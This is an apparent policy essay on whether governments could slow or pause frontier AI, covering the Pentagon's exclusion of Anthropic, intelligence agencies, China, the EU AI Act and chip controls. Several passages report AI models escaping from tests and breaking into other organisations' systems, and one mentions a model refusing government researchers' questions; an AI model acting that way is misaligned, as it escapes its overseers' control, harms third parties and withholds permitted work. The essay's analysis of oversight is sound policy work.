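The state used its purchasing power here to loosen a developer's restrictions. Procurement does not inherently favour caution, because the buyer gets whatever it presses for if the supplier gives in. The department may not have objected to limits in principle. OpenAI says its own defence contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Amodei gave a less generous explanation in an internal memo that leaked in March, calling the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater".

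### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. The older, section 3252 of Title 10, dates from 2010. It lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from information systems used for purposes such as intelligence, military command and weapons if there is a risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert them. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, lets agencies exclude a supplier from both prime contracts and subcontracts.

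Lin, who heard the challenge to section 3252 in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the designation and Trump's government-wide ban on 26 March, and ruled against the government on nearly every claim on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* quotes her finding that the risk assessment rested on "a core misunderstanding" of the technology, which the company could easily have cleared up. The department based its case on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, that called Anthropic a hostile company. Two days after the memo's date, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing "I think we are very close here." Lin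 also found that no law let Hegseth order contractors to boycott the company in their private business, but she left the department free to pick another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, sided instead with the government on the 2018 act. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts that in April the court declined to suspend the exclusion while the case went on, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military purchases during a war. On 25 September it upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions but held that the 2018 act turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

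The two courts looked at some of the same incidents. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential military operation would breach its terms. In Lin's account, the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. She also found that before the designation, Amodei had told the department he did not object to the operation. The majority needed only to find Hegseth's fear reasonable, which is much easier than showing that sabotage was likely. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 act, like section 3252, requires malicious intent.

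Lin's ruling gives the better account of what Anthropic was likely to do, but the majority's reading matters more for other companies. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so if a refusal that the developer openly intended can count as a supply chain risk, the department could exclude almost any of them. When Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, it argued that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026).

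On 18 November, the government opposed Anthropic's request for a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

As of the start of December 2026, the Defense Department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, while other agencies can buy from Anthropic. In September, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026), officials were preparing to move all classified work off the company's models by October. On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk, in an interview that Freedom Bunker's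 *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces. Less than two weeks later, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 had become available to government customers on Amazon's cloud. Anthropic sets its own condition for this use, requiring public-sector security teams to pass its vetting first.

### A day's revenue

The agreement at the centre of the dispute, worth at most $200 million over two years, was small for Anthropic. The company took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's reading of its stock market filing. That is about $183 million a day, so even at its ceiling the whole agreement was worth little more than one day of sales.

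| | Dollars a year | Share of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department agreement, at its ceiling | $100 million | 0.15% |
| All contracts with government agencies | Under about $670 million | Under 1% |
| Loss that Anthropic feared from full exclusion | At least $2 billion | At least 3% |

The share in the middle row comes from the company's prospectus, as reported in Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, and the dollar figure is that share of the third-quarter rate. The share probably understates how much revenue depends on the government, because it counts contracts with agencies, while much of the military's use of Claude runs through other companies' platforms.

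The last row comes from Anthropic's evidence in court, where the company said full exclusion could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even if that means only $2 billion, it is 20 times the agreement's yearly ceiling. Anthropic had a strong reason to estimate high because it was suing over its losses, but the government offered no evidence against the figure.

### Why contractors leave

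Most of the feared loss would come from customers other than the government. Defence contractors had built Claude into products that they sell to the military, and after Hegseth's post many began looking for ways to stop using it. Trade associations told the court that their members faced terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and had no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Claude. Such a contractor may find it cheaper to drop the supplier entirely than to prove that two parts of its business are separate.

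The alarm also spread beyond defence. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic about the risk of being associated with the company. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

Companies under close federal supervision have a further reason to follow a government ban on a supplier, since the officials who impose it may also regulate them. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which dropped Claude after Trump's order, is also the conservator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Lin's injunction does not cover the agency's actions as conservator.

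The law required less of contractors than they had feared. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a note from the law firm Wiley, government lawyers conceded in court that under section 3252 contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the department, and could even use it as a general tool to write software for a national security system. Hegseth's post had not said so, and for weeks contractors had to rely on that post.

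Anthropic did well despite its exclusion. According to thezvi, it grew 45% in the third quarter, slower than before mainly because competing models were stronger. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that it raised $81.3 billion on the stock market in November. This suggests that a leading developer can absorb the loss of the Defense Department alone, though a smaller company that sold mainly to the military could not. It doesn't show that exclusion is harmless, because Lin's injunction had suspended the broadest measures after four weeks.

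### Buying safer models

Purchasing works best as a safety tool when the government asks for something a developer can supply without changing its main business. Independent testing before use is the clearest example. The Defense Department already tests each new Claude model for its own purposes, and it could add tests for dangerous capabilities or attempts to escape human control. It could also require suppliers to protect model weights against theft and to report serious incidents promptly. If several large agencies asked for the same things, developers would have reason to adopt them as standard practice rather than keep a separate process for one customer.

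The September ruling may have strengthened this tool. If the 2018 act does not require bad motives, an administration could try to exclude a developer because its models behave unreliably, for instance after an escape like the one OpenAI disclosed in July. No agency has tried this, and the full court may still narrow the ruling.

A government's leverage as a customer does not extend to stopping a training run. thezvi puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, 4,000 times the ceiling of the military agreement. He also interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI systems learn to improve their successors. A company with those plans would not leave its chips idle to keep a customer worth 0.15% of revenue.

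The boycott Hegseth announced would have been far more powerful. Amazon rents computers to Anthropic and also works for the military, so, read literally, a ban on "any commercial activity" would have cut Anthropic off from some of the machines it uses to train and run its models. Such a boycott is the one way purchasing could come close to halting development, and Lin held that it was unlawful.

Even with the legal power, the Defense Department would be an odd choice to enforce a pause, because it wants capable models. It used Claude in the Iran war after its talks with Anthropic had collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited by Freedom Bunker. Other agencies have similar reasons to keep buying. Booz Allen, a government contractor, says one analyst with an early version of Mythos reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team months.

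## What can intelligence agencies contribute?

How long the United States could safely slow down depends largely on how far behind its rivals are, which American companies can only estimate. Amodei estimates that Chinese developers are six to twelve months behind, and that six-month range is as long as the pause the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. Intelligence agencies could narrow the range. They could also look for undeclared data centres, help companies protect their models from theft, and assess dangers that only people with classified knowledge can judge. They are well suited to finding large buildings and testing what a model knows about weapons, but much less suited to following research.

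### How far have foreign programmes got?

Intelligence agencies can do part of the work of assessing foreign AI developers without secret information. Analysts start by testing the models a developer has released, which is easy when the developer publishes the weights, as several leading Chinese companies do. Then they estimate the developer's supply of chips, electricity, researchers and money. Both steps describe the recent past, because a company finishes a model before releasing it. To learn about models still in the laboratory, an agency has to intercept messages or recruit someone who works there. The other government's intentions are the hardest to discover, such as whether it would treat an American pause as a chance to get ahead or as a reason to talk.

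Private researchers handle the first step well. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones in various evaluations over the past year.

Intelligence agencies can add evidence on how much of China's AI progress comes from American models. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets a follower catch up cheaply. The main official account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a September advisory from the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. In it, the agencies accuse six companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from American models since at least late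 2024. The companies allegedly got access through resellers known as "transfer stations" and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement".

If that is right, an American pause would slow Chinese developers too, as AI Futures Project argues. But a count of copied text doesn't show how good the Chinese models would have been without it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also concluded in a November report that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities taken from American models. The report has a classified annex, so the public cannot assess all the evidence.

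The companies noticed the problem first. In testimony to a House committee in April, Mahmood (2026) cited publications on distillation that Google and Anthropic had released in February, seven months before the advisory. But each company sees only its own traffic, and the agencies say the Chinese developers spread their requests over many providers to avoid detection. Someone who can compare records across companies has a better chance of seeing the whole campaign. The agencies also judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaign, which a company would struggle to establish from its own logs.

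If an intelligence agency missed a rival's breakthrough, the United States could be overtaken while it paused, and a false alarm could start a race. In the late 1950s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles, which helped justify a large American build-up. In 1961, satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of these missiles.

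Better information corrected that mistake, but Qian doubts that it would calm Washington today. When Qian asked people there how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, nobody had a clear answer, and their policies implied that a larger lead is always better. Qian thinks they mistake China's ambitions for achievements and its resources for useful capabilities. An accurate estimate would still help a president who wanted to pause defend that decision, though it might not persuade anyone else.

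### Hidden data centres and diverted chips

A large training run is hard to hide because it uses so much electricity. A modern AI chip draws roughly 1.5 kilowatts once cooling and networking are included, so 100,000 of them need about 150 megawatts, as much as some 120,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph the substation, heavy power lines and rows of cooling equipment that a site this size needs, and infrared sensors can detect its heat.

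Analysts can date the construction of a data center by comparing pictures taken months apart, then check the site against power records and purchases of transformers and generators. Pictures won't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or running an existing one for customers. An agency needs an informant, an intercepted message or access to the network to find that out.

Private researchers can buy satellite images too, and in open countries they can read planning permits and company reports. They would have much more trouble finding a site that a government had disguised or put underground. Intelligence agencies have found such sites before. In 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom. A data centre offers fewer clues than a nuclear plant because it handles no radioactive material and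 looks like many legal buildings.

Investigators can also trace chips forward from the few factories that make the best ones. They can compare production with recorded sales and follow each large order through resellers, customs declarations and payments. If a buyer in a third country claims to have installed 10,000 chips, they can check whether its building has enough power to run them. Journalists can follow some of this through trade records and resale advertisements, but they cannot compel a bank or a shipping company to open its files. The method misses computing power that a developer rents legally abroad, because those chips never leave their declared location.

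A long pause would make all of this harder, because better methods would keep reducing the compute needed to reach the frontier. The table applies the lowest and highest yearly reductions that Barnett cites to a training run that needs 100,000 chips today.

| Yearly reduction in compute needed | Chips needed after two years | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 150 megawatts |
| Threefold | About 11,000 | About 17 megawatts |
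| Sixtyfold | About 28 | About 0.04 megawatts |

The sixtyfold case is extreme, and neither rate is certain to hold for two years. But even at the slower rate, the hidden site would need to be only as large as an ordinary commercial data centre. Distillation leaves even less to detect, because a developer copying another's model needs less computing, electricity and basic research, according to the advisory reported in The Tribune's *US NSA and other agencies warn China AI firms copying capabilities*.

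Satellites are of little use once AI progress comes mainly from ideas. An analyst reading a stolen research memo has to recognise that a change in training method matters. People who can do that are scarce and can earn far more at an AI company. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) urged the US government to recruit people who can forecast AI capabilities and identify how they might cause harm, as well as technical staff. Turmoil in the intelligence leadership is unlikely to have helped. The Daily Beast's *Secret Chaos Inside Trump’s Spy Agency Exposed*, which relays reporting by The New York Times, describes months of upheaval at the office that coordinates the 18 US intelligence agencies. The office had three directors in 2026, one of them acting.

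### Keeping models from thieves

If a rival stole the weights of the most advanced American models during a pause, it would catch up with companies that had agreed not to develop anything more capable. If nobody noticed the theft, the US government would still believe the country was ahead.

Intelligence agencies watch foreign hacking groups and can tell a company which methods to expect. Their specialists can try to break into the company's systems and report what they find. The FBI can investigate suspected spies on the staff. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that agencies can't share some intelligence because doing so would reveal its source, but they can still pass on what they have learned from running secure facilities.

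AI companies need help protecting their systems from state hackers. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* relays a Financial Times report of 4 December that puts both companies at or below level 3 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND Corporation. Protection at that level may stop criminals but probably not a skilled state service. The ratings are uncertain because the newspaper relied on two unnamed people, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, and Anthropic says RAND had no access to its systems. Better evidence comes from Anthropic, which acknowledged in an August risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and state hackers using advanced techniques, and said that no leading developer had reached the necessary level (The Free Press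 Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) describes the report).

Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official, told the Financial Times that protecting AI models better against theft would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and limiting employees' access. She said these steps could slow the development of new models. A government that demanded them would therefore be steering AI development, even if its only aim was to prevent theft. CSET says building defences against state hackers could take years, because the companies must protect models that millions of strangers use.

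Spies also want research secrets, which they can memorise. Frudd (2026), in *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage*, reports that authorities arrested a Saudi software engineer at OpenAI in October over allegations that he had hidden a recording device in an office used for confidential meetings. In testimony published by the Hudson Institute, David Feith argues that American counterintelligence has to follow important technology into private laboratories and data centres, because Chinese intelligence has strong reasons to do the same. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the Justice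 Department set up a task force in November to protect American AI from foreign states and criminals.

The US government's security record is mixed. US officials suspect hackers tied to China of using an AI tool to break into systems at several agencies, including the CIA and the FBI (The Straits Times, *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*). The CIA system was unclassified and used for analysing public information, and an official said no secrets were lost (Gulf News, *US agency breaches raise alarm*). The break-in is therefore weak evidence of how well agencies guard their classified networks. Job cuts at CISA, the cybersecurity agency that works most closely with private companies, are a more direct reason to doubt that the government could protect several AI developers at once.

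Excessive suspicion can also do harm. Many researchers at American AI companies are foreign, and a hunt for spies that drove them away could strengthen the programmes it was meant to hold back.

### Threats that need classified knowledge

If a model describes how to build a nuclear weapon, a private tester may be unable to tell whether the design would work. Most of the people who can tell work for governments, and the law forbids them to publish the answer. They can write test questions, put them to the model on secure computers and grade the replies against classified data. They can then tell the developer whether the model needs stronger safeguards, without revealing which answers were correct.

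Government agencies already test AI models for dangerous abilities. CSET reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the American nuclear arsenal, evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. CAISI and the national laboratories have used classified data to do similar work on chemical and biological risks, and the NSA's secret cyber benchmark covers hacking. Outsiders can still test whether a model finds software flaws, gives accurate answers from published biology or tries to deceive its users. But they cannot check the final judgement about weapons, so a mistake that lets a dangerous model reach the public, or leads officials to hold back a harmless one, could go uncorrected.

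Encryption is a recent example. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) reports that unreleased models from the two companies found weaknesses in some of the mathematical problems that keep online data secret. On 2 December the NSA called the discoveries a "significant threat" to encryption, though a joint statement with other officials said the risk was not immediate and widespread. The NSA knows far more than the companies about which government systems depend on the affected methods and which foreign services have been storing encrypted messages to read later.

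Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) also warn in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* that a hostile state could develop an AI system quite different from anything private companies are building, a threat that tests of American products would not reveal. They want governments to be able to evaluate such dangers independently, starting with experiments on how people could misuse existing models.

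### American companies are harder to watch

US intelligence agencies may be able to lawfully collect more information about a laboratory in Beijing than about one in San Francisco. The CIA has no police powers at home, and agencies generally need a court order to wiretap someone in the United States for foreign intelligence. Congress imposed that requirement in 1978, after investigators found that agencies had spied on American activists.

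The restraint matters for a pause because the most advanced work is American. Zelikow and colleagues suggest that governments prepare a list of options for the moment when AI systems begin to improve themselves, but officials can choose among them only if they know what the newest models can do. Wasil and colleagues propose regular interviews with employees, a hotline, and embedded auditors. These auditors would be outside evaluators with privileged access inside the companies, modelled on the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. A civilian agency could do all of this openly, without spies, and employees might speak to it more freely than to an intelligence agency.

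### Should security agencies run AI policy?

The case for spending on foreign intelligence is strong even for someone who distrusts most government involvement in AI. Intelligence on rivals' progress is useful whether a state decides to pause, steer or race, and collecting it doesn't commit the state to any of them. If a rival is close, the government knows to negotiate or keep a pause short. If the rival is far behind, there is less reason to hurry. Companies cannot fill this role, since they can use fear of China to argue against being regulated or for tighter limits on their competitors.

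On 4 October 2026, President Trump greatly expanded the intelligence community's role by putting Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", named after the administration's preferred term for AI. Clayton would now lead "broad domestic technology and economic policy discussions" (DiMolfetta, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, 2026). The force has 120 days to recommend how to oversee AI, and Clayton is considering requiring companies to report incidents (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026).

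In *Locked Down*, an essay written after the Hugging Face break-in, Leicht explains how such power could grow without anyone planning it. Once the NSA tests new models before their public release, it can delay a release just by taking longer. Once the findings are classified, only the agencies have the information to decide what to do next, so they can argue that they should get the next job too. Leicht doesn't think officials are acting in bad faith, and he accepts that the security risks are real. He worries that each step will look sensible during a crisis, and that people who want AI to be safe will support these steps until they find themselves shut out of the decisions.

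Leicht would keep civilian agencies such as CAISI involved, have Congress pass a modest law soon, and build up outside evaluators until they are better at testing than the NSA. After the Hugging Face break-in, two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, examined what had gone wrong at OpenAI. Leicht thinks many people would have felt much worse if an intelligence agency had done it. Outside evaluators can study escapes and deception, but they are less useful for nuclear weapons, where the knowledge itself is secret.

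A further problem is that Clayton both oversees the agencies that estimate China's progress and leads the policy that depends on their estimates. After the arrest at OpenAI, he said the case showed why "winning the global super intelligence race is a national security prerogative". An analyst who concluded that China was far behind, and that the United States could slow down without falling behind, would be giving Clayton unwelcome news.

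Separating the two jobs would help. So would publishing regular estimates of foreign progress that state how confident the agencies are but leave out their sources, and sending the full versions to Congress. CSET sees a case for keeping some capabilities ambiguous for a while to give officials time to prepare, but warns that too much secrecy could lead to mistrust and misunderstanding between countries. That risk would be acute during a pause, because a foreign government that could not tell whether American companies had stopped might assume they were continuing in secret.

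## What can governments outside the United States do, alone or as allies?

Foreign governments could restrict frontier AI themselves, whatever the US government decides. China governs the only companies close to the American leaders. The European Union can bar a model from a large market, and the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea supply things essential to building new AI data centres. But most of the world's AI computers are outside these governments' jurisdictions. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion piece, puts about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity in the United States, 15% in China and 5% in the EU, which leaves about 5% for everyone else.

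### China can halt its own developers

Since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public has had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials test the model with questions before launch and can block its release by withholding registration.

Beijing has used this system mainly for political censorship. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 kinds of risk, starting with content that violates "core socialist values". Under the standard, developers should test each model on at least 2,000 questions, and a model must refuse at least 95% of a separate set of forbidden questions. The 2023 rules exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China. A developer could therefore train a far more capable model for internal use without registering it.

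To stop training, Beijing would have to use its considerable direct authority over companies. In November 2020, regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to begin. The next year, the government banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects, which wiped out most of the tutoring industry. State-owned firms run the electricity grid and the telephone networks, so officials could cut off a data centre that ignored an order.

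China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining is the closest precedent for switching off computers across a country. The University of Cambridge estimated that China had nearly half of the world's Bitcoin computing just before the crackdown, almost none in July 2021, and was back to about a fifth by September, as miners resumed in secret. Frontier training would be harder to hide than mining, which works on small, scattered machines with ordinary internet connections. Beijing could probably stop its largest AI companies within days, but would have more trouble with small projects.

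China has not used these powers to slow frontier AI, and it wants its companies to catch up with the American leaders. Because they are behind, a Chinese pause would not directly slow those leaders, but it would weaken the American argument that a US pause would give China the lead. It could also end the supply of strong Chinese open-weight models, since Chinese law lets the government require a licence to export certain technologies, and officials could try to apply that requirement to publishing weights.

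### The EU can close its market

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, applies to any company that sells a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever the company trains it. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a threshold that GPT-4 probably exceeded in 2023. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

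The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. Article 91 of the act lets it demand documents from a developer. If the answers are inadequate, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model and request access, including to source code. Under Article 93, it can require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict sales of the model or withdraw it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). At Anthropic's third-quarter sales rate, 3% would be about $2 billion, or 11 days of revenue. A withdrawal order could cost a company more, because it would lose its European sales while the order lasted.

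By early December the Commission had used only the mildest of these powers, the request for information. It sent its first formal requests in late August. Some concerned the safety of advanced models, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In early November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their models had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems. The companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said officials had learned of some from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

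The Commission received the companies' replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Bloomberg's sources expect formal investigations to open in December or January, but a Commission spokesman would confirm only that officials were assessing the replies (Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*). The Commission has not announced an Article 92 evaluation of any model, restricted a model or fined a developer.

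These investigations could settle how far European law reaches into development. The AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on sale, and the break-ins happened during tests. But Article 55 requires developers of the riskiest models to reduce risks from developing them as well as from selling them. If the Commission relied on Article 55 and the EU's courts agreed, the Commission would gain some control over how American companies run tests in California, provided they still wanted to sell in Europe. If the exemption prevailed, most of the Commission's power would begin when a model is released.

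The Commission's last resort against an American developer is to shut it out of the market. Virkkunen has said that a company should not market a system it calls very dangerous, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The EU already has such a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. Since 2 December, nobody may sell or use them in the EU, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*. That ban is easy to define because anyone can see what such an app does. To exclude a frontier model, officials would have to prove a danger that may appear only in expert tests, and their evaluation unit had just 36 staff in July, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

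### Britain can test models but not block them

Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models, but the companies give it access voluntarily and it has no power to stop a release. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that the government is considering how to require companies by law to report serious AI incidents. Officials would then learn what had gone wrong, but the reporting requirement would not let them halt anything.

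Britain's existing laws are poorly suited to a pause. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block takeovers of AI companies, but it does not let them stop a training run. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets them make emergency regulations, but these lapse after 30 days.

A British government with a majority could pass a new law quickly. In 2020 the Coronavirus Act became law six days after ministers introduced it. A British prime minister might therefore find it easier than an American president to get clear legal authority for a pause. But Britain has much less frontier AI development to pause, apart from Google DeepMind, which is based in London.

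### How quickly would a chip cut-off work?

An AI chip needs three things that few companies make. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines print its finest circuits. A factory uses those machines, and many others, to make the processor. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor feed it data fast enough to keep it running. The table's last column gives rough estimates, based on the several months a leading chip spends in production.

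| Item | Main makers | Location | Time before deliveries of AI chips fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | Netherlands | A year or more, since factories keep the machines they have |
| Leading processors | TSMC | Mostly Taiwan, some in Arizona | A few months |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Mostly South Korea; Micron is American | Weeks to months, depending on stocks |

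The Dutch government could shorten the first delay by also forbidding ASML from servicing machines it has already sold. Barnett points out that new ways of making chips have taken decades to mature, so these chokepoints should last for some time.

None of this would switch off chips already in data centres. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, the low end of the estimates Barnett cites. Effective computing power, which combines the two, would then grow sixfold a year, and would still grow threefold a year if no new chips arrived.

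| Time since deliveries stopped | Effective computing power if deliveries continue (today = 1) | If they stop | Delay for developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 | 3 | About 5 months |
| 2 years | 36 | 9 | About 9 months |
| 3 years | 216 | 27 | About 14 months |

The true delay might be longer, because chips wear out and researchers need them for experiments that produce better methods. It might also be shorter, because companies could move chips from serving customers to training. On these assumptions, a cut-off slows development by months over several years, so it is a poor way to stop a dangerous training run that is already under way.

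Chip-making countries could get faster control over future chips by changing what they sell. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes limits on production, a global registry that tracks each chip to its buyer, and chips that stop working without a renewable licence. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that some of these hardware features still need development. Tracking is more practical, and Barnett thinks following new chips from the factory is considerably easier than finding old ones.

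The countries best placed to cut off American AI companies are also among the most vulnerable to US retaliation. ASML's EUV machines contain light sources made in San Diego, so the US government could stop the Netherlands from making them. Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military support.

### What allies add

If a country restricts exports on its own, customers may just buy from another supplier. The United States faced this problem after October 2022, when it limited sales of American chipmaking equipment to China while Dutch and Japanese companies could still sell theirs. The Netherlands and Japan followed with their own controls in 2023. A coalition trying to slow AI would face the same problem with memory chips, because Micron could keep supplying American buyers if South Korea stopped.

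Allies can save effort by sharing test results. If British testers find that a model helps people build weapons, they can share the finding, apart from any secret details, and other governments can act without repeating the tests. Britain and Norway agreed in November to explore closer cooperation on testing between their AI institutes, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*.

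Shared rules also make it harder for a developer to avoid restrictions by moving. If Britain restricted training but France did not, a London company could open a laboratory in Paris and train its models there. A rule covering both countries would prevent this, but the company could still move its training to California.

Acting together would also give governments more influence over AI companies and over the US and Chinese governments. Proposals for joint action usually concern "middle powers", a loose term for countries with real influence but far less than the United States or China. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that none of them can match American or Chinese AI capabilities alone, but that together they can keep a meaningful degree of technological independence.

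Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil, along with EU members, admit a model to their combined markets only after mandatory safety tests and independent audits, according to a summary of their commentary in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). This could well persuade companies to accept testing, because a test costs little compared with losing all those customers. It would be much less effective at securing a pause, because a developer that fears falling behind might give up the foreign sales instead.

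*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) is a joint statement that the President of the Republic of Finland launched on 21 September with leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission president. It calls for mandatory testing before release and asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. The statement isn't binding and doesn't specify the thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes.

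The second statement, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, lists nine states as well as companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Its signatories promise a common framework for evaluating models and a public store of test results. The developers also promise mechanisms to shut down models under their control, "including during training and internal use". If a government later ordered a pause, the companies would already have a way to stop.

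Nobody has agreed when to use the mechanisms, though. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the declaration sets no shared risk limits and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks enforcement power. The US Treasury secretary took part in the talks, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

Some of the states that control the chip supply are also missing. The Netherlands signed both statements and Japan signed the Paris one, but South Korea and Taiwan are on neither original list. A coalition without them can bargain with access to its markets but has much less power over the supply of computing.

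### The threat of retaliation

The main objection to such a coalition is that the United States can punish its members. After trade talks with Canada collapsed in August, the United States put a 50% levy on at least $20 billion of Canadian goods, according to GZERO Media's *Stuck in the middle?*. That dispute was about trade, but Trump has also accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, so a European order against OpenAI or Anthropic could provoke similar retaliation.

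Washington could also withhold the technology, as it did in June, when its export controls on two Anthropic models covered people in allied countries too. A government that threatens to close its market to American AI has to consider whether its own companies and cyber defenders could manage without it. Gideon Rachman argues in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026) that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will deepen that dependence.

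China can retaliate too. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from the company's Chinese factory, European carmakers ran short of chips, and the Dutch government suspended its takeover order after seven weeks.

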